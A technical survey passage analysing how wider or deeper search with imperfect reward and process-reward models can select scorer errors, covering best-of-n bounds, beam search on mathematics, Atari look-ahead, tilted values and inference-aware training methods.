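*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) checks steps with formal tools instead of a completer, which works only for reasoning that a program can check. For ordinary written mathematics, direct judgements of steps remain hard to replace. In a September 2026 comparison, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that the Qwen team's PRM from early 2025, whose training labels were filtered for agreement between sampling and direct judgement, still had the best overall ProcessBench score.

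## What wider and deeper search does to a fixed scorer's errors

Searching more with a trained scorer raises the chance of finding a good answer, but also the chance of finding a bad one that the scorer overrates. Which effect is stronger depends more on which candidates the scorer gets badly wrong than on the average size of its errors.

### The upward bias of a maximum

Suppose n candidates all have the same true worth, and the scorer adds an independent error ε to each, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Each score is right on average, but the highest score is too high on average, because the wrapper picks the candidate with the most favourable error. Call that error M. For any t > 0,

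e^{t·E[M]} ≤ E[e^{tM}] ≤ Σ_i E[e^{tε_i}] = n · e^{t²σ²/2}.

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the largest of several positive terms cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln n)/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest at t = √(2 ln n)/σ, where it becomes

E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln n).

The bound is somewhat too high for pools of ordinary size, as the values for σ = 1 show.

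| Candidates | Expected largest error | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

In this example, every candidate is equally good, so the bias doesn't harm the choice. It only misleads someone who treats the winning score as an accurate measure of quality. When the candidates differ in quality, the bias can also lead to a worse choice.

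### A proposed limit on useful candidates

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, use this bias to predict how wide a beam search should be. Their model of a selection step has one correct candidate and n − 1 incorrect ones, and the correct one is better by a gap Δ. The correct candidate's score is a single draw and has no bias. The best incorrect score has an upward bias of about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), which exceeds the gap once n is larger than

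n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

A gap equal to σ gives a limit of about 3 candidates, a gap of 2.33σ gives 16, and a gap of 3σ gives 91. If the formula is right, a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search.

However, the model includes exactly one correct candidate no matter how many the generator draws, so every extra draw is wrong. A real generator that succeeds a quarter of the time would add one correct candidate for every four draws on average. With a gap equal to σ, the two assumptions give very different chances that the top-scoring candidate is correct.

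| Candidates | Exactly one is correct | Each is correct with probability 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55% | 45% |
| 16 | 26% | 64% |
| 100 | 8% | 80% |

Dalal and colleagues call their model a worst case and n̂ a lower bound on the safe number of candidates. They also expect search beyond n̂ to degrade performance, but it need not if the generator keeps producing correct candidates. Even with only one correct candidate, the scorer is still useful at n̂. With a gap of 2.33σ and 16 candidates, the correct one scores highest 70 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for a random pick being correct.

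### Conditions for a real decline

Let g(x) be the average true quality of candidates that score x. If best-of-n draws its candidates independently from one generator and the winner scores x, the winner's expected quality is g(x), regardless of n. Adding a candidate never lowers the winning score. So if g rises over the whole range of scores, more candidates always improve the winner's quality on average, and quality can decline as n grows only if g falls somewhere among the high scores.

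With normally distributed quality and independent normal errors, g never turns down. If quality has mean μ and standard deviation τ,

g(x) = μ + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] · (x − μ),

which is a rising straight line. Writing E(n) again for the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, the winner's average score and true quality are

score: μ + √(τ² + σ²) · E(n)

quality: μ + [τ²/√(τ² + σ²)] · E(n).

With τ = σ = 1, the best of 16 answers scores 2.50 above the mean, but its true quality is only 1.25 above. The best of 1,000 scores 4.58 above the mean, and its true quality is 2.29 above. As the search widens, the score overstates quality by a larger amount, but quality still rises. A very noisy scorer of this kind wastes computation but does not make the answers worse.

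g(x) can decline at high scores if the errors have heavier tails than quality does. Suppose quality is normally distributed, but the frequency of large errors falls only as a power of their size. A candidate with an extreme score then almost certainly has ordinary quality and an extreme error. At very high scores g(x) falls back to the mean, and best-of-n eventually does no better than a single draw.

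The scorer may also be noisier on unfamiliar candidates. Suppose the pool has n familiar candidates, scored with normal errors of standard deviation 1, and n unfamiliar ones that are 2 points worse, scored with normal errors of standard deviation 2. Let E(n) be the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. If the familiar candidates' true quality is set to zero, the best familiar score averages E(n) and the best unfamiliar score averages 2E(n) − 2. The two are equal when E(n) = 2, at about 28 candidates of each kind, and beyond that the best unfamiliar score is higher on average. With far more candidates, the wrapper picks an unfamiliar one nearly every time, which is worse on average than picking at random.

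Systematic error can do even more damage. In the earlier example of prefix B, 2 per cent of continuations were wrong but outscored all the others, so best-of-n's failure rate approached 100 per cent as n grew.

Searching deeper adds another problem, because a search that prunes at every step must keep at least one viable prefix each time. If each step has a 2 per cent chance of discarding the last viable prefix, the search still has one after 30 steps only about 55 per cent of the time. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves a bound of this multiplicative form for PRM-guided search. It also shows that a beam of width w helps, because the search then fails only if at least w bad prefixes outscore every viable one.

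### Exact look-ahead in Atari games

The clearest case of noisier scores on unfamiliar states comes from *Improve Agents without Retraining* (Hallak, Dalal and colleagues, 2021), which added a search to agents that had learned to play Atari games without one. The agents used Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and had trained on 50 million frames. The search ran the game emulator, so its predictions were exact. It tried every sequence of up to four actions, applied the agent's value function to the final states, and took the first action of the best sequence.

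Looking ahead made the agents play worse in many games, sometimes as badly as a random agent. The largest drop came from looking a single step ahead, where the search chose the same action as the original agent in only 18 per cent of states in Breakout and 2 per cent in Frostbite.

The drop came from ordinary errors in the value function, which the search selected. Changing the wrapper also changes the correct values, but that change alone could not have caused the drop. By a standard result in reinforcement learning, choosing actions by exact look-ahead with the original agent's exact value function does at least as well as the original agent.

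Hallak and colleagues trace these errors to states that the agents rarely visited in training. In one Breakout position, the ball is falling and the agent should move left. Its values for the current position correctly favor that move, but a one-step search moves right, because the agent gives the lowest values to the states that follow a left move and overrates the states that follow other moves, which it has hardly ever seen. Across 200 episodes, the Bellman error (the mismatch between an action's value and the value computed one step later) was about 1.5 times as large for other actions as for the agent's own choice in Breakout, and twice as large in Frostbite.

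Their correction assumes that values have errors of standard deviation σ_o if the sequence begins with the agent's own choice, and a larger σ_e otherwise. With A possible actions and a search of depth d, the maximum over the other sequences has an extra upward bias of approximately

√(2 ln A) · (σ_e√d − σ_o√(d − 1)) − (σ_e − σ_o)/2.

They estimate the two standard deviations from the Bellman errors and subtract this penalty, multiplied by the discount γ^d, from the value of every first action except the agent's own. With σ_o = 1, σ_e = 2 and a depth of two, the penalty before discounting is 2.5 for four actions and 3.9 for eighteen, the number of actions in Frostbite. The uncorrected search also did the most harm in Frostbite.

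With the correction, scores rose steadily with depth. At depth four, they were more than double the original agents' scores in several games and about five times as high in BeamRider. In Asteroids, though, plain search worked as well as the corrected version.

The derivation assumes that the errors are independent, normal and average to zero, and that rewards during the search do not help identify the best action. The errors in the Breakout example look more like systematic overrating of unfamiliar states. The penalty helps against that too, because it discourages any departure from the agent's usual choice. Hallak and colleagues also multiplied the penalty by a tuned constant. A very large constant would restore the original agent, so tuning protects against a loss, but it cannot by itself produce a fivefold gain, so the look-ahead must have contained useful information that the uncorrected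 search failed to use.

Another remedy is to run the search during training, so that the agent learns about the states the search will reach. Hallak and colleagues trained DQN agents this way without any correction. After two days on the same hardware, agents with a depth-four search outscored plain DQN in all five games reported, including Asteroids, where they scored 17,929 and plain DQN scored 1,664. Plain DQN couldn't use the emulator for planning, so the gain combines better values with the direct benefit of looking ahead. Still, the result is consistent with AlphaZero-style programs, which train with search and usually improve with more of it.

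### Best-of-n with an imperfect reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 paper on reward model overoptimisation described how best-of-n sampling from language models first improves the outputs and then worsens them as n increases. Later theory explains how much a given error in the reward model can distort the results of the search or sampling procedure.

Huang and colleagues measure a reward model by ε², its mean squared error on ordinary answers from the generator. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely, so the mean squared error on its chosen answers is at most nε², and the average error is at most ε√n. Suppose one answer in a hundred is overrated by 0.5 and the rest are scored exactly, so that ε is 0.05. A hundred draws then include at least one overrated answer 63 per cent of the time.

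Their main bound on how far best-of-n falls short of an ideal policy is, up to a constant factor,

R_max · C · ln(R_max/ε)/n + ε√n.

R_max is the largest possible reward, and C measures how rarely the generator produces the answers that the ideal policy would give. The first term is the shortfall from drawing too few answers, and the second is the shortfall from relying too heavily on the reward model. At the best n, the total shortfall is of order ε^{2/3}, whereas the best possible method achieves order ε. A matching lower bound shows that best-of-n cannot do better in general.

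Inference-time pessimism, a method proposed by Huang and colleagues, draws N answers and finds a threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) equals 1, where β sets how cautious the method is. It then goes through a set of answers, accepting each with a probability that rises linearly from 0 at λ to 1 at the maximum reward, and returns the first one accepted. The threshold limits how much more likely any answer can become, so drawing more answers no longer strengthens the selection for high scores. The guarantee assumes that the reward model's average squared error on the generator's answers is small, and the best β depends on C and ε, which developers rarely know.

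In experiments with up to 8,192 answers per question, best-of-n did better than the worst case. These were the changes in accuracy, relative to a single answer, for the language model Phi-3-Mini on grade-school mathematics:

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
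| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

At the one large n reported, best-of-n did worse than a single answer only with the smallest reward model. With the other reward models, performance may have peaked at a smaller n and already begun to fall. Pessimism used the best β found for each case, and many of its differences from best-of-n were not statistically significant.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that average reward is often the wrong measure because people usually judge open-ended answers by comparing pairs. They instead study the win rate, the chance that the chosen answer beats an ordinary one, and measure the reward model's error by how often it gets such comparisons wrong. A few rare answers of enormous value can dominate an average reward but hardly affect a win rate. Under these definitions, best-of-n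 with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

Best-of-n can still overoptimise in this setting, since the part of the bound due to reward-model error grows in proportion to n. Sriraman and Block's remedy is to draw N answers and return a random one from the top N/M. With 1,000 answers and M = 10, this means picking at random from the best 100. By the reward model's ranking, the chosen answer beats an ordinary one about 95 per cent of the time, and drawing more answers hardly changes this. The method assumes a suitable M and a reward model that ranks pairs of ordinary answers well. They expect tuned best-of-n to remain more common when there is no need to increase N safely.

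Both remedies stop the selection from moving ever further into the highest scores. If g is still rising there, they may exclude a better answer.

### Beam search with a weak and a stronger scorer

Dalal and colleagues tested their theory on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using beam widths from 1 to 4. At width k, each of k partial solutions produced k continuations, and the search kept the k highest-scoring of the k² candidates, so width 1 involved no selection. One scorer was perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, with more predictable solutions ranked higher. The other was Math-Shepherd's process reward model.

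| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The PRM was clearly the better scorer for search, but these results do not test the formula for n̂, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ and instead inferred the predicted limits from the results. They also did not observe the PRM's predicted decline, since accuracy was highest at width 4, the widest beam they tried, for all three generators. Wider beams would have taken too much compute. At width 4, a run on one subject with one random seed already took about a week on a single GPU.

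With perplexity, accuracy dropped by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral, but the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 and 2.7 points, so the declines are only suggestive. If they are real, independent normal noise is an unlikely cause, because it would reduce the benefit of selection without making the result worse. A systematic preference for fluent but wrong reasoning would explain them better.

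Dalal and colleagues also examined 25 cases in which a search of width 1 gave the right answer and a search of width 4 gave a wrong one, and found that the wrong solution consistently had the higher score. This is weak evidence of a special failure, because a wider search tends to find higher-scoring solutions whether they are right or wrong.

They suggest comparing widths 1 and 2 on a small set of questions before widening the search. This assumes that the pilot questions resemble the ones in use, and would miss a decline that begins only at greater widths. They also look at the margin between the top two scores, which was below 0.1 in 44 per cent of perplexity-guided selections in one subject. A small margin may mean that the scorer cannot distinguish between the candidates, or that they are equally good.

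They also propose subtracting the estimated bias from the best score, but they have not tested this. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate in a pool would not change the ranking. The Atari correction could change the choice because it penalised unfamiliar actions but not the familiar one. A similar correction for beam search would need a way to tell which prefixes the PRM scores less reliably.

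### Tree search against best-of-n

Even with a stronger PRM, searching over partial solutions may not beat choosing among finished ones. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared several search and sampling procedures on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using one 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator and the matching PRM.

| Wrapper | Average accuracy |
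|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the last step's score | 72.7% |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.8–71.9% |
| Greedy search, keeping the best of 6 or 20 next steps | 71.2–71.6% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
| Majority vote among 8 answers | 71.4% |
| Best-first search | 46.0–48.1% |

Beam search and MCTS did not differ significantly from best-of-8, though they generated much more text. Greedy search was slightly but significantly worse. Best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, did far worse and reached fewer complete solutions than the other methods.

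At least one of the eight sampled answers was right for 79.8 per cent of problems, so best-of-8 often rejected a correct solution. Cinquin and colleagues argue that the PRM's errors affect tree search more than best-of-8 because tree search also relies on scores for unfinished solutions. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also lower on problem types outside the PRM's training data.

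The lower correlation at early steps could occur even if the scores were accurate. If every opening of a solution has a success rate of exactly 0.5, a perfect value model gives them all the same score, which cannot predict which attempts will succeed. Separating the PRM's errors from this unavoidable uncertainty would require comparing its scores with success rates measured from many continuations. The wrapper results are more direct evidence, and MCTS fits the explanation because this version used PRM scores only for completed solutions.

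Cinquin and colleagues also tried to improve greedy search by letting it sample next steps until the expected gain in PRM score was too small to justify another sample. This method assumes that the PRM ranks next steps correctly. It reached 70.5 or 71.4 per cent, depending on how the required gain changed during the search, and was significantly worse than best-of-8. The search was evidently limited by something other than its ability to find steps with higher PRM scores.

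### Correct solutions lost to pruning

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured how often pruning removes every correct solution. They compared beam search with independent sampling on coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. The scorers were PRMs and value models trained on final outcomes, and the generators were based on Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B.

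On grade-school problems, PRM-guided search had over 20 percentage points more coverage than independent sampling with one finished solution. This advantage disappeared by 16 solutions, and at 32 the search was about 5 points behind. The gap was larger on harder problems. For DeepSeekMath at 32 solutions, search guided by a value model trailed by 3 points on the easiest level of MATH and 24 points on the hardest. It trailed by 33 points on the hardest level when the training data excluded that level.

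Coverage favours independent sampling because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is correct, even though a user would still have to pick that one out. Beam search also produces solutions that share their openings, so they tend to fail together. If independent sampling overtakes beam search on coverage, that therefore doesn't mean beam search returns worse answers, and a beam can keep the wrong prefixes even when they are scored by their exact success rates.

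In tests that bear more directly on the scorer, Yu and colleagues attributed 77 to 89 per cent of failed searches with the value models to selection, meaning that the search had a viable prefix and dropped it. They counted a prefix as viable if any of 4 or 16 sampled continuations reached the right answer. That includes some lucky recoveries from bad steps, which probably raises these figures.

They also isolated the first selection step and increased the number of candidates to as many as 256. More problems then had at least one viable candidate, but the chance that the scorer kept one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. The candidates at this step are independent draws, so a real fall means that g decreases at high scores for at least some problems. Gaussian noise with the same variance for every candidate would not cause such a fall.

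Yu and colleagues report benefits from two simple methods that rely less on the scorer. Such methods depend on the generator producing correct solutions often enough without close guidance. This is least likely on the hardest problems, where search is most needed.

### Filtering and maximin selection

Two proposals from 2026 leave the scorer unchanged and alter which partial solutions the wrapper keeps. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, study searches that score each next token by its probability, estimated from samples. A token with a true probability of one in a million that appears once in a hundred samples gets an estimated probability of 1 per cent. Many such tokens can crowd the correct prefix out of the beam.

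If the correct next token has probability 1/C, ordinary beam search may need on the order of C² samples per step to keep the correct prefix. Discarding tokens whose estimated probability is below a threshold reduces this number to roughly C.

The guarantee assumes that the correct prefix is more probable than every other prefix of the same length, by an average margin of at least κ per token in log-probability. If another prefix differs only in its last token, the whole margin has to come from that token. At step t, the correct token must therefore be at least e^{κt} times as probable as any alternative, which is about 148 times for κ = 0.1 and t = 50. Given the exact probabilities, always taking the most probable token would then find the correct answer without any search. The filter reduces sampling error, but it can't recover a correct line of reasoning if the generator assigns it a lower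 probability than a wrong one.

Joo and Klabjan's maximin search instead tries to avoid filling the beam with prefixes that share the same scoring error. Of the N available prefixes, it selects a set of m that comes close to maximising

Σ_i s_i − B√(Σ_i Σ_j K_ij),

where the sums run over the selected prefixes, s_i is a prefix's PRM score, and K_ij is the similarity of two prefixes, from 0 to 1. The wrapper computes similarity from the PRM's internal representations. If the PRM's error varies smoothly from one prefix to a similar one, and B limits how large and how variable it can be, the penalty equals the greatest total error the selected set could have. The method therefore chooses the set with the best worst case.

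The penalty is 2B for two identical prefixes and 1.41B for two entirely dissimilar ones, so the wrapper will replace a duplicate with a different prefix that scores up to 0.59B lower. This helps when the PRM overrates a whole family of similar solutions, but not if it overrates dissimilar prefixes just as much.

B is also unknown in practice. Joo and Klabjan estimate it with a heuristic based on how much the PRM's scores vary within a solution. On 100 problems from MATH, search with this estimate solved 79, compared with 76 for ordinary PRM-guided beam search. Search with fixed values of B solved between 71 and 78, so a poor choice of B can do worse than no penalty.

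On the grade-school problems and a 500-problem subset of MATH, maximin search scored between 0.2 points lower and 4.4 points higher than ordinary PRM-guided beam search, depending on the generator and the number of solutions. It beat best-of-n by 0.4 to 4.4 points, while ordinary beam search beat best-of-n in only three of the eight comparisons. The average relative improvement of 17 to 35 per cent that Joo and Klabjan report depends heavily on two competition sets of 30 problems each, where solving one or two more problems makes a large percentage difference. The paper's text and table also give different results for one of these sets.

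They then added independent random noise to the PRM's scores. At a standard deviation of 1, accuracy fell by 12.7 per cent with ordinary beam search and 1.4 per cent with maximin search, relative to each method's result without noise. They derived the penalty for errors that similar prefixes share, so this test shows that a varied beam can also help against independent errors. It doesn't test the smoothness assumption. That would require measuring whether a PRM's real errors are alike on similar prefixes.

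## Rewards and values that are correct for only one decoding procedure

In the Atari and mathematics experiments, wider or deeper search did harm by selecting a scorer's errors. Exact values can also do harm, as prefix B showed, if they are correct for a decoding procedure (a way of using the scores to produce text) other than the one in use. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give a case in which this harm grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

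### Tilted values

Developers often want high-reward answers that still resemble the generator's usual output. A standard way to express this is to sample answers from the distribution

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^{r(y)/β},

where π_ref(y) is the generator's probability of writing answer y, and r(y) is the reward. A smaller β favours high rewards more strongly.

A language model writes one token at a time, so it needs a score for unfinished answers. The tilted value of a prefix s is the average exponentiated reward when the generator completes s in its usual random way:

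V(s) = E[ e^{r(y)/β} | y begins with s ].

The sampler draws each token with probability proportional to the generator's probability for that token times the tilted value of the resulting prefix. If the values are exact, the finished answers follow π* exactly, because π* gives each prefix s a total probability proportional to π_ref(s)V(s).

Developers usually train such a value model on sampled continuations, so it estimates how good a prefix is when the rest of the answer is also sampled, but beam search continues the prefix differently.

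### Beam search with exact values

In the counterexample, every answer is a string of H zeros and ones, and the generator picks each at random with equal probability. The reward depends on the first token and on the second half of the string:

- An answer that starts with 0 earns 1 if its second half is all zeros, and nothing otherwise.
- An answer that starts with 1 always earns 0.5.

For H = 20, the example prescribes β = 0.080. The exponentiated rewards are then 262,144 for a reward of 1, 512 for 0.5, and 1 for 0. After an initial 0, a random continuation has ten zeros in the second half with probability 1/1,024, so the tilted value is 262,144/1,024 = 256, plus about 1 from the failures.

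| First token | Tilted value | Best reward still reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 257 | 1 |
| 1 | 512 | 0.5 |

The other tokens in the first half don't affect the reward, so these values stay the same for the first ten steps. The number of prefixes doubles at each step. A beam of width 8 can hold all eight prefixes of length three. At length four, there are eight prefixes that start with 1, each worth 512, and eight that start with 0, each worth 257. The beam keeps the first group and drops every prefix that could have earned the full reward, so the search returns an answer worth 0.5.

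A beam of 512 has the same problem at the tenth token. A beam of 513 keeps one prefix starting with 0, which is enough because adding a zero at the eleventh token raises that prefix's value to 513, just above the other prefixes' values. For a string of H tokens, the width must exceed 2^{H/2−1}, which is more than 500,000 when H is 40.

A beam of width 1 would have succeeded with the plain optimal value, which is the best reward still reachable from a prefix. It would have chosen 0 first because that choice has a value of 1 and the alternative has 0.5. In the second half, it would have chosen 0 each time because a 1 reduces the reachable reward to zero. The tilted value is low because random continuation rarely produces ten zeros in a row. But beam search doesn't continue at random, and it would have chosen correctly in the second half using the tilted values if it had kept the prefix.

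The sampler for which these values are exact does better. It starts with 0 about a third of the time, and when it does, it almost always earns the full reward. Its average reward over all samples is about 0.67. The best of ten such samples earns the full reward 98 per cent of the time.

In this example with twenty tokens, beam search fails when β is above about 0.072. Below that, the tilted value ranks 0 first and a beam of width 1 succeeds. More generally, β log V(s) approaches the plain optimal value as β approaches zero.

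Rohatgi and colleagues also give a version that uses plain averages of the reward, which soft labels from sampled continuations estimate. Answers starting with 1 now get a reward of only 1/512, but that is twice the average for answers starting with 0. Beam search with a width of up to 512 returns an answer with a reward of 0.002, while sampling in proportion to reward gets at least a third on average.

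Both versions require rewards with intermediate values. If every answer is either right or wrong and the search considers every possible next token, even a beam of width 1 will reach a right answer when guided by exact success rates. This is because the best next token always has a success rate at least as high as the current prefix's, so a rate that starts above zero never falls to zero. In mathematics and code with automatic checking, the failure therefore requires errors in the values or a search that tries only some of the possible next steps. It is a greater concern for graded rewards such as helpfulness, though the example is a worst case and beam search gets higher rewards than sampling on some other problems.

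### Backtracking with imperfect values

A sampler that only moves forward is exact if its values are exact, but small errors in the values can accumulate. In another example from the same paper, the generator chooses among the letters a, b and c at random, and an answer must not contain c. The correct sampler would choose a and b equally often. If the value model overrates every prefix ending in a by 10 per cent, the sampler picks a over b 52.4 per cent of the time. This bias is hard to notice over a hundred letters, but over ten thousand it produces about 5,240 a's, while the correct sampler would almost always produce between 4,850 and 5,150.

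The proposed remedy is a sampler called VGB, which can delete tokens as well as add them. At each step it does nothing with probability one half. Otherwise it moves to a neighbouring prefix, chosen in proportion to these weights:

- adding a token has a weight equal to the generator's probability for that token times the estimated value of the longer prefix;
- deleting the last token has a weight equal to the estimated value of the current prefix.

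If a prefix's value is inflated, the sampler is more likely to add the token that leads to it, but also more likely to delete that token later. These effects cancel in the long run, so the sampler visits each complete answer in proportion to π_ref(y) times its value at the last token, however wrong the values of unfinished prefixes are. If the exact reward of a complete answer is available, the sampler's long-run distribution is exactly π*.

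If each intermediate value is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true tilted value, then about H²(1 + ε)⁴ steps of the walk, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to bring the distribution of complete answers as close to π* as desired. Values that are wrong by a factor of two raise this bound sixteenfold. The walk may also stop at an unfinished prefix, and the program then has to rerun it, so the total grows roughly as H³, compared with H steps for the forward sampler.

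This robustness has limits. On the exponentiated scale, the plain optimal value, which made beam search succeed, overstates the tilted value of an initial 0 by a factor of about 1,000. This overestimate makes the bound on VGB's running time about a trillion times larger, though the actual time could be much shorter.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for values whose relative errors are small only on average over good answers. Most good answers then keep a reasonable share of the probability they should have, and best-of-n can select among them. But ordinary training usually controls squared error, and they show that a small average squared error in β log V(s) is not enough for any sampler that lacks the exact final reward.

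In the tests with learned values, VGB usually came closer to the target distribution than forward sampling but used more computation. For Python test cases written by a model with half a billion parameters, VGB's error in the distribution of lengths was 70, compared with 92 for forward sampling, a gap of about two standard errors. The two methods performed similarly on the other measures. These experiments used short, constrained texts, so they provide little evidence about long mathematical solutions.

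### Rewards transformed for best-of-n and worst-of-n

Developers can also adapt the reward to the wrapper they plan to use. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this with reinforcement learning. It trains a generator to produce outputs that beat the base model's when both models use the same wrapper. A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution has moved from the base model's, limits the change.

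They prove that for any wrapper there is some transformed reward for which ordinary reinforcement learning gives the best generator. The proof doesn't provide a practical way to find it, so they propose a method in three steps:

1. Calibration: replace an answer's reward with its quantile, the share of the base model's answers to the same prompt that it beats. In their experiments they estimated this from 100 answers per prompt.
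2. Transformation: convert the quantile u into e^{tu} for a positive t, or −e^{tu} for a negative t.
3. Training: run ordinary reinforcement learning with the KL penalty on the transformed reward.

A positive t suits best-of-n. With t = 10, moving an answer from the 90th percentile to the top gains 63 per cent of the reward's range. A negative t suits worst-of-n, which represents an attacker who draws many responses and uses the most harmful one. With t = −10, moving an answer from the bottom to the 10th percentile gains the same 63 per cent.

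The reason for the difference is visible in two imaginary models with the same KL divergence from the base model. The cautious model never gives an answer from the base model's bottom half and is otherwise unchanged. The ambitious model gives an answer from the base model's top tenth 58 per cent of the time, and draws from the remaining nine tenths as before when it doesn't. Applying the paper's formulas gives these win rates against the base model, with both sides using the same wrapper:

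| Model | Single answer | Best of 4 | Worst of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 75% | 69% | 97% |
| Ambitious | 74% | 86% | 70% |

A comparison of single answers would hardly distinguish the two models, but the choice matters a great deal once a wrapper selects among four.

In experiments with Google's PaLM 2 models, training for best-of-4 raised the best-of-4 win rate over the best competing method by up to 3 per cent on helpfulness and 8 per cent on summarisation. Training for worst-of-4 raised the worst-of-4 win rate by up to 5 per cent on harmlessness. These win rates were measured with a larger reward model that matched human preferences about 77 per cent of the time. Calibration alone also improved single answers on two of the three tasks, so part of these gains may come from calibrating the reward rather than from matching it to the sampling procedure.

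The best exponent t depends on n. An exponent of 5 worked better for best-of-2, and 10 worked better for best-of-4. Both beat the competing methods at every n tested, up to 32, so a modest mismatch in n reduced the benefit but did not eliminate it.

*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several rewards at once. In its simplest example, an answer is a number y between 0 and 1, one user's reward is 1 − y², and another's is 1 − (1 − y)². Standard training on the average reward produces a model that always answers 0.5, which gives each user 0.75. If each user will instead pick the better of two draws, the best model spreads its answers evenly between 0 and 1. Each user then gets 0.83 on average with two draws, but only 0.67 with one.

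They found the same pattern when training a 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their models combined the two better than models with standard training when used with best-of-4, but not without it.

### Fine-tuning with the wrapper in the loop

Another option is to keep the scorer fixed and run the sampling procedure while training the generator. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) drew 32 answers to each problem, had a fixed verifier trained to predict correctness pick one, and adjusted the generator according to whether the chosen answer was correct. The generator learns to write sets of answers from which that verifier chooses well.

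Training a 2-billion-parameter model for best-of-32 raised its best-of-32 accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 26.8 to 30.8 per cent. Accuracy also rose at every smaller number of draws, including from 22 to 26 per cent for single answers. The single-answer gain is relative to the untrained model, so it shows that training for best-of-32 needn't harm single answers, but not that it is the best way to improve them.

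Changing the selector mattered more than changing the number of draws. Chow and colleagues also trained models with the true reward as the selector. When the learned verifier selected their answers, these models did substantially worse than the model trained with that verifier, though still better than the untrained model. Training with the true reward raised pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 answers is correct, from 60 to 67 per cent, while training with the learned verifier produced no significant gain. Pass@32 is the accuracy best-of-32 would achieve with a perfect selector.

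Training a model to succeed in one attempt can also make it less likely to succeed when given many. On a coding benchmark, standard reinforcement learning lowered pass@16 from 61.6 to 59.8 per cent, whereas training for pass@16 raised it to 67.1 per cent.

The opposite loss, in which training for pass@k lowers single-answer accuracy, is harder to explain. On any one question, raising the chance of a correct answer improves both measures. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, trace the conflict to the way training weighs different questions. If the model solves a question with probability p, training for pass@k multiplies that question's influence by

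k(1 − p)^{k−1}.

For k = 8, the multiplier is 3.8 when p = 0.1 and 0.06 when p = 0.5, so hard questions dominate training. Because all questions share the same model parameters, learning to solve the hard ones can make the model worse at easier ones.

For example, suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard question from 10 to 12 per cent and lowers it on an easier one from 50 to 45 per cent. Average single-answer accuracy falls from 30 to 28.5 per cent, but average pass@8 rises from 78 to 82 per cent. Barakat and colleagues prove that a small enough training step has these opposite effects whenever the two objectives' gradients conflict. Progress on hard questions may also help with easy ones, so the gradients don't always conflict.

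A model trained for one way of combining answers may not suit another, even with the same number of draws. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers both pass@k and majority voting. If a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, its pass@8 is 94 per cent, but a majority vote of the same eight answers will usually choose the wrong one.

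The method in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano, November 2026) depends even more heavily on its wrapper. It trains five small add-ons to one language model and draws one answer from each. On Sudoku puzzles this raised pass@5 from 74.2 to 80.3 per cent compared with five draws from a single trained add-on. Making the single add-on five times as large brought no improvement, so the gain didn't come from extra parameters. Only 6 per cent of the puzzles were solved by all five add-ons, and 44 per cent were solved by exactly one. These figures imply that one add-on has an average accuracy between 27 and 39 per cent, so a system that drew only one answer would lose most of the benefit.

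### Alternating search and value training

Some systems, such as AlphaZero, train the scorer and the generator together on the results of each round of search, then use both in the next round. ReST-MCTS* (2024) uses a tree search to find solutions to problems with known answers. Its value model learns a measure of progress based partly on how many steps remain on the shortest route in the tree to a correct answer. This target presupposes a search that can find such a route, and a system that writes only one continuation may not find it, even from a prefix that deserves a high score.

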